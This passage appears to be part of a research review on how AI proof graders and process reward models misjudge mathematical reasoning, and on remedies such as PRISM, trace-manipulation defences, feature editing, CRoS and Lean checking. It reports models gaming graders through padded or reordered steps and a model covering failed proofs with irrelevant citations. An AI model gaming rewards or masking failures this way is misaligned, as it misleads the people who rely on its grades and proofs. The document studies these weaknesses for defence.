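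This should help any proof whose method someone has already posted, but a proof with a new method still gets compared with the most similar posted solution. RefGrader also counts a contradiction with the reference as an error. That is sound if the contradiction is real, since a correct reference can't prove something false. But the grid solution has nine strips and the averaging solution has ten terms, and a careless grader could mistake that difference for a contradiction.

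The route matters most for partial credit. A complete proof can earn 7 just for being valid, but an incomplete one has to earn marks from a list that usually comes from the official solution. Ma and colleagues' experts complained about this in the generated schemes. For one problem that asked for a bound, the competition's own scheme gave partial credit for any weaker bound that a solver could justify, while the generated scheme gave it for completing steps of the official proof. A solver who proved a weaker bound by other means could therefore get nothing. A developer who used partial credit as a training reward would steer the model towards the official route well before it could complete any proof.

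### Skipped algebra and obscure theorems

A proof can also lose marks under presentation rules that apply to every route. The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems by six models, and 43% of the proofs are correct. Its 13 judges had taken part in the IMO or reached the final stages of selection for it. They labelled each proof correct or incorrect, following guidelines that limited the omissions and slips a correct proof could contain. A proof with one omission too many therefore gets the same label as one that makes no sense.

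Dekoninck and colleagues set the limit to keep judges from being too strict, and refined it in a pilot on about 300 proofs. When two judges read the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. If judges make mistakes independently, this rate implies that each is wrong about 5% of the time. Most of the reviewed disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, not because the rules were unclear.

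Ma and colleagues gave more explicit instructions to the models that *wrote* the ProofBench proofs. The models were told not to skip any computation and to use a theorem only if it was well known, roughly meaning that it had a name and something like a Wikipedia page. Using a result from a research paper that isn't taught in school or early in a degree would "immediately give you a zero grade", so a proof could score zero even if every line was valid.

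There is a good case for such rules. An obscure theorem may contain the whole difficulty of the problem, and a grader can't easily check that it exists or establishes what the proof needs. Models also misuse citations. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same geometry problem from the 2004 IMO shortlist in over 15 of its solutions in the Open Proof Corpus, often in proofs that had nothing to do with geometry, and always where it seemed to be stuck. Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, only 114 included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem. So when a model skips a step, a grader has reason to suspect that it couldn't do the step.

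Proofs that take an unusual route are probably at a greater disadvantage, because they are more likely to rely on a less familiar theorem and because what counts as routine algebra depends on which methods the reader knows. The solver and the grader may also be following different rules. ProofGrader's flexible prompt doesn't repeat the ban on obscure results, and it tells the grader to accept different lemmas and correct shortcuts unless the problem forbids them.

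Training data would be better with separate labels for "invalid" and "not explained well enough". A developer could then penalise both and still tell them apart. If they share a label, a grader trained on the data cannot learn that the obscure theorem was true.

### Testing for the route itself

There is very little direct evidence that valid proofs lose marks *because* they are unconventional. None of the results above compares the marks of valid proofs by common and rare routes. The closest example is o3's coordinate proof, but it lost marks for a mislabelled point. The complaint about partial credit shows how a scheme could penalise another route, but not how often graders do so. Some evidence suggests the opposite, such as the extra marks for elaborate frameworks.

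Researchers could study this further with the Open Proof Corpus, which has about 2,200 correct proofs, often several for the same problem. They could sort the proofs by approach, run model graders on them, and compare how often the graders reject common and rare approaches to the same problem. The corpus may have few of the most interesting proofs, though, because judges could decline to grade solutions they found too complex or convoluted.

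Marks for different routes must be compared on the same problem, because the route a model takes depends partly on the problem's difficulty. Dekoninck and colleagues noticed that models tend to use coordinates on easier geometry problems and synthetic arguments on harder ones, where they often confuse angles. Even a perfect grader would therefore give synthetic proofs lower average marks across a whole dataset.

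A cleaner test would use newly written proofs, both valid and flawed, by common and rare methods, matched as described in the section on controlled tests. Full proofs should also be matched for polish, and the valid ones shouldn't contain false starts or obscure theorems. The researchers would then swap the reference solution. The scores below are invented.

| Valid proof | Reference uses the common route | Reference uses the rare route |
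|---|---|---|
| Common route | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Rare route | 5.4 | 6.0 |

The anchoring effect is the 0.6 points each proof gains when the reference takes the same route. It can't come from one proof being harder to read, because each proof is compared only with itself. The rare route still scores 0.8 points lower when averaged over the two references. This gap could be a bias against rare methods, or the rare proof could be harder to check despite the matching. Giving the same proofs to mathematicians who specialise in the rarer method would help to separate these explanations.

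Experts who haven't seen the reference solutions, or a formal proof checker, also need to verify that the proofs are valid. Otherwise, experts who share the grader's preference might reject some of the rare proofs before the test begins, and the results would not show the bias.

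## Attempts to make graders follow the substance

Changing a grader's passing score reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so a useful remedy has to widen the gap between how often valid and invalid steps pass. Developers have tried changing how they train graders, editing graders' internal features, having graders explain their judgments, and using software for some of the checking.

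### Training on pairs of next steps

PRISM, the training method that Agrawal and colleagues propose, changes what a PRM learns from its labels. Standard training moves each correct step's score towards 1 and each wrong step's score towards 0, one step at a time. PRISM shows the PRM two candidates for the next step after the same partial solution, one right and one wrong, and minimises

loss = log(1 + exp(score of wrong step − score of right step))

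PRISM trains the grader only to widen the gap between the scores of a right step and a wrong one. Suppose a right step scores 0.85, and a nearly identical step with an arithmetic slip scores 0.80. Standard training pushes the second score strongly towards 0, which may also lower the first because the two steps share most of their text.

The human labels in PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. Agrawal and colleagues raised the total to about 220,000 by using later steps from the same solution as the wrong candidates, so the "wrong" step may well be true in roughly seven out of eight pairs.

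PRISM then dropped the pairs in which the PRM scored the wrong step higher, because such pairs are hard to learn from reliably. But these pairs also show the PRM's clearest mistakes, which could include scoring a fluent error above a valid but unconventional step.

The table shows the results on PRMBench for the Qwen PRM.

| Extra training | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps passed | A pass multiplies the odds of a correct step by |
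|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 69.3% | 1.4 |
| Pairs from human labels only | 92.8% | 60.6% | 1.5 |
| Standard training, with later steps added | 94.0% | 67.0% | 1.4 |
| PRISM | 87.3% | 47.1% | 1.9 |

The share of correct steps that the PRM fails (false negatives) nearly tripled, from about 5% to 13%, though Agrawal and colleagues call the rise marginal. If errors were independent, the chance of passing every step of a correct ten-step solution would fall from 62% to 26%. The trade still looks worthwhile on this benchmark, because a pass became better evidence that a step is correct. PRISM also kept its advantage when they varied the passing score, so it isn't just a stricter version of the same grader.

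The results on ProcessBench are less favourable. On its OlympiadBench problems, PRISM raised the share of errors located from 54.6% to 58.5%, but lowered the share of correct solutions accepted from 85.5% to 72.6%. The score that combines the two fell on three of the four problem sets. (The table's headings for the two rates appear to be swapped, since the original PRM's figures closely match those its developers report the other way round.)

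PRISM seems to have improved the PRM's ability to judge the order of steps more than its ability to judge whether they are true. On PRMBench, the PRM's score for circular reasoning rose from 55 to 66, while its average on the tests for false statements, contradictions, inapplicable rules and confident errors stayed at 71. A circular argument uses its conclusion too early, much like a solution in which a later step has been moved forward.

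This is a problem for valid solutions that reorder or skip steps. In the example from the section on controlled tests, a solver calculates a = 6, then independently calculates b = 4, and adds them. PRISM's method can label "b = 4" wrong as an opening step, although either calculation can come first. A solver who knows that the first n odd numbers add up to n² can go straight to 100 for the first ten, but a PRM trained to expect the intermediate steps may mark that line wrong. Agrawal and colleagues don't test this. Tracking which steps depend on which, as Shihab and colleagues do before reordering, could remove some of the bad pairs.

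Agrawal and colleagues also used both versions of the PRM to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model solved 42.5% of GSM8K problems when trained with PRISM and 31.2% when trained with the original PRM, but PRISM led to slightly worse results on two of the other five benchmarks. They don't give the model's accuracy before training, so it isn't clear how much either grader helped.

### Flagging manipulated traces

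Shihab and colleagues tried three simple defences against the padding and reordering that misled Math-Shepherd. The first takes the lower of two scores, one from the PRM and one from a small language model that judges the whole solution. The second looks for scores outside the range of ordinary solutions. The third subtracts a penalty for each step.

| Defence | Padded traces caught | Reordered traces caught | Ordinary traces flagged | AUROC |
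|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower of two scores | 19% | 34% | 5–6% | 0.72 |
| Unusual scores | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Length penalty | 13% | 22% | 4–5% | 0.63 |

The AUROC is the chance that a defence rates a random manipulated trace as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Even the best defence missed about two-thirds of the reordered traces and four-fifths of the padded ones.

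The second defence was bound to fail because, as Shihab and colleagues define it, it rejects unusually low scores, while gaming a grader means getting high ones. The first and third defences flag a trace if its new score is more than 10% above the original trace's score. The length penalty lowers the new score when there are extra steps, so it caught fewer padded traces than reordered ones. It can still reduce the score gained by padding when it doesn't flag the trace.

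The need to compare a trace with its original also limits how a developer could use these defences, because a model in training produces only the finished trace. Taking the lower of two graders' scores doesn't require an original and should reduce false positives, but a valid solution then needs a high score from both graders. Adding a second grader doesn't help if both give low scores to an unfamiliar method.

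### Editing the grader's features

Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, try to remove spurious cues from inside a PRM. They collect wrong steps that the PRM scored highly, use sparse autoencoders to look for features whose activity differs between these and all other steps, and average out their influence:

adjusted score = Σ (score with the feature set to z) × (how often the feature takes value z)

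If a stock phrase activates a feature that raises the score, the grader now scores every step as if that feature were active at a typical level.

They tested the adjustment with two PRMs and three language models, using the PRM to guide each solution as the model wrote it. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. The adjustment lowered the scores of the wrong steps that had been scored highly by about 0.04, while editing random features had almost no effect. This comparison is good evidence that the chosen features affect the score. The inspection study by Dontsov and colleagues made no such comparison.

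*Causal Reward Adjustment* doesn't show that the features are stylistic. The comparison group includes wrong steps that the PRM scored low, so the search could pick out any feature that raises scores, even one that helps the PRM check algebra. Scores also fell generally in the published example of a guided solution, and the paper gives no false-negative rate.

The labels may also be unreliable. In one published example of a highly scored error, the problem is to find a in the equation 8x³ + 4ax² + 2bx + a = 0, whose three roots multiply to 32. The printed trace correctly sets −a/8 equal to 32 and gets −256, but the accompanying text says it drops the minus sign and answers 256. If mistakes like this were common in the labels, the method would learn to suppress features of valid steps.

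Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) choose features more carefully in *SteerRM*. They work with reward models that score whole responses, not steps, and target the models' preference for Markdown, the markup used for headings, bold text and lists. They had a language model write 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown and one without, then switched off the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the difference. Since the content is the same in each pair, a feature found this way is much more likely to track format.

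The test asks a reward model to choose between a right and a wrong response. Sun and colleagues averaged the results over six models:

| Which response has the better formatting? | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The wrong one | +7.3 points |
| Neither | −1.0 points |
| The right one | −5.1 points |

The models made fewer mistakes when formatting was misleading and more when it had been a useful hint, as we would expect if they had stopped relying on Markdown. Overall accuracy rose by only about half a point, and accuracy on mathematics by 0.3 points. Removing a format bias makes a grader fairer, but it doesn't teach it to find false steps.

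The same approach could probably remove a step grader's preference for certain line breaks or phrases. It would be much harder to apply to a preference for familiar methods, because two different methods can't have the same content.

### Writing a critique first

A grader that writes a critique before its verdict can use the critique to redo a calculation or work out what a gap in the argument requires. But on PRMBench, a passing verdict from PRISM, which writes no critique, is about as informative as one from ThinkPRM or GenPRM, which both write one. So scores can also be made more informative without a critique.

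Writing a critique isn't enough by itself either. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on the olympiad proofs in Hard2Verify. Without training as a grader, the model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and flawed solutions) of 37%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Verdicts that the software couldn't read counted as wrong, which may explain part of the low score. Training the model to solve problems didn't help, leaving it at 34%, but training it to grade with the human labels in PRM800K raised its balanced accuracy to 63%.

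The reward used to train these graders penalises both kinds of error. For a flawed proof, it is

reward = 0.7 × (share of correct steps passed) × (share of incorrect steps failed) + 0.3 if the overall verdict is right

A grader that passes everything gets 0, because the second share is zero and the verdict is wrong. If the last two of six steps are incorrect and the grader fails only the last one, it gets 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65.

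But this reward depends only on the labels and the verdict, so the grader could base its verdict on appearances and then write a critique to match. The critique is also a reasoning trace, so it too can be fluent but wrong.

A critique should help most when a solution uses a valid but unfamiliar method. A grader checking the solution with L-shaped strips could count the squares in each strip and confirm that the strips cover the grid. Or it could write that the solution omits the standard formula, and fail it. Neither Agrawal and colleagues nor Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested critique-writing graders on valid solutions that use common and rare methods for the same problem, so there is little evidence about which outcome is more likely.

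### Rewarding reasoning whose order matters

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, address a related problem, in which a model writes plausible steps that play no part in reaching its answer. They shuffle the lines of a trace and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. If L is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens according to a frozen copy of the model, then

CRoS score = L(original order) − average L(shuffled orders)

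They use two shuffles per trace. Among the sampled responses with the right answer, they rank the traces by this score and add a bonus from −0.3 for the lowest to +0.3 for the highest, while wrong answers get no bonus.

This method puts traces at a disadvantage if their lines can be safely reordered. For example, shuffling three independent cases in a valid proof would barely affect the conclusion, so the proof would score close to zero. Yu and colleagues choose shuffles at random, without checking whether any step depends on another. Because the method also ranks responses, even when all eight responses to a problem are right and correctly laid out, four get a below-average reward, and training makes those four less likely. A proof by cases could be one of them even if every line is valid.

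Shihab and colleagues take the opposite approach and count it as a fault if a permitted reordering changes the score. Both approaches are reasonable for their own purposes, but dependence on order is not a sign of validity, because a false rule can also be essential to an answer.

Yu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. Its accuracy was 46.8% when trained with CRoS and 41.8% when rewarded only for right answers. With 500 test problems of each kind instead of 100, CRoS's advantage shrank from 5.0 points to 1.3.

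Another model also judged the reasoning. With CRoS, 19.4% of responses had both a right answer and valid reasoning, compared with 18.8% without it. But CRoS also produced more right answers, and about 42% of right answers had valid reasoning either way. For a larger, 12-billion-parameter model, that share rose from 46% to 51%. CRoS may therefore improve the reasoning of some models, but there is no sign that it made the smaller model's right answers more trustworthy.

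CRoS did make the traces acknowledge outside influence more often. When a planted hint changed the model's answer, the trace acknowledged the hint 34% of the time, compared with 19% for the model trained on right answers alone. However, the model also became more likely to follow wrong hints and less likely to decline unanswerable questions.

### Checking steps in Lean

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. A proof is usually a series of commands called tactics, and each step must follow from the definitions and results already available. Confident prose or a familiar layout has no effect on whether Lean accepts a proof. If the formal statement matches the problem, a wrong proof has almost no chance of passing.

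In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) use these checks to train models that write Lean directly. If a proof fails, the tactics before the first error get one reward, and the failing tactic and those after it get another. With 64 attempts per problem, one model's solve rate rose from 56.7% to 59.2% on the MiniF2F benchmark but stayed at about 19% on ProofNet. A second model gained less than a percentage point on each. Lean had 15 seconds to check each proof, so a valid proof that took longer would presumably have counted as a failure.

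Most mathematical reasoning is in prose, so a person or program has to translate it before Lean can check it. Lean can confirm by direct calculation that the odd numbers from 1 to 19 add up to 100. But if a model pairs that calculation with the false claim that any arithmetic series adds up to the square of its number of terms, Lean will still accept the code.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues built a large set of AI-written proofs in which each step pairs a sentence of prose with matching Lean code. Claude models wrote each proof in one attempt, without feedback from Lean, so the errors are ones the models made while trying to succeed. Lean found the first step that failed, and a separate model call judged whether the mathematics was wrong or only the code. If the whole proof passed, this call instead checked whether the prose matched the code. The labels therefore depend partly on a language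 model's reading of the prose.

The final set has 10,634 proofs and about 152,000 labelled steps, with no human annotation. To check the labels, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read 99 proofs from an early version without seeing the labels. It disputed 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct and found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Many of the disputed proofs had failed because of the code, so the researchers removed every proof whose first failure was in a purely formal category.

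The problem remained after this filter. In the two largest categories of supposed mathematical error, which make up about half of the remaining incorrect proofs, the judge found 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. If the judge is right, at least a fifth of all the remaining incorrect proofs have a valid step marked as their first error, and every later step is marked wrong too. Claude models both wrote and judged the proofs, so the judge may have missed some real errors.

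Lean-based labels can therefore penalise a valid argument because it is hard to translate. Removing purely formal failures avoids some false labels, but it also removes sound arguments that the models couldn't express in Lean, so the grader isn't trained to accept them. The theorems are mostly about algebra, inequalities and number theory, with only a little combinatorics, so a proof that cuts up a grid would probably be rare in this set. It would probably also be harder to formalise than one that manipulates equations.

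The labels were still useful. The table compares versions of Qwen3-4B that had the same amount of training. Each benchmark uses its own measure, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on Lean-based labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
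| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The first row is the weakest evidence, because LeanPRM-Bench's labels come from the same process as the training labels. Four leading commercial models mislabelled the same 26 of its 200 proofs, and the benchmark's own labels may be wrong for some of them. The gains on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are more convincing, since people graded those proofs. On ProcessBench, the human labels worked much better. In ProcessBench, a poorly justified step counts as an error only if the gap affects the solution's validity, while a gap in a Lean proof makes the step fail. The combined scores don't show how far each kind of error fell.

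### The remedies compared

"Mainly reduces" refers to what the developers measured where they reported error rates, and otherwise to what the method should do.

| Remedy | Mainly reduces | Cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | False positives | Retraining on existing labels | Fails more valid steps, and may penalise shortcuts |
| Lower of two graders' scores | False positives | A second grader for every trace | Misses most manipulated traces, and both graders may distrust the same method |
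| Causal Reward Adjustment | False positives | Training autoencoders, labelling steps and rescoring each one several times | May suppress useful features; false negatives unmeasured |
| SteerRM | Both, when formatting misleads | Matched pairs and a compatible autoencoder | Tested only on whole responses; can't isolate a bias against methods |
| Critique before the verdict | False positives | Much more computation per trace | The critique may be wrong, and its fairness to rare methods is untested |
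| CRoS | Steps that don't affect the answer | Rescoring shuffled copies of each trace | Can favour false steps and penalise valid ones that can be reordered |
| Lean for formal proofs | False positives, almost entirely | Writing everything in formal language | The formal statement may not match the problem, and slow proofs may time out |
| Lean-based labels for prose | Both, to an unknown extent | Two model calls and a Lean check per proof | Marks some valid steps wrong and favours arguments that are easy to formalise |
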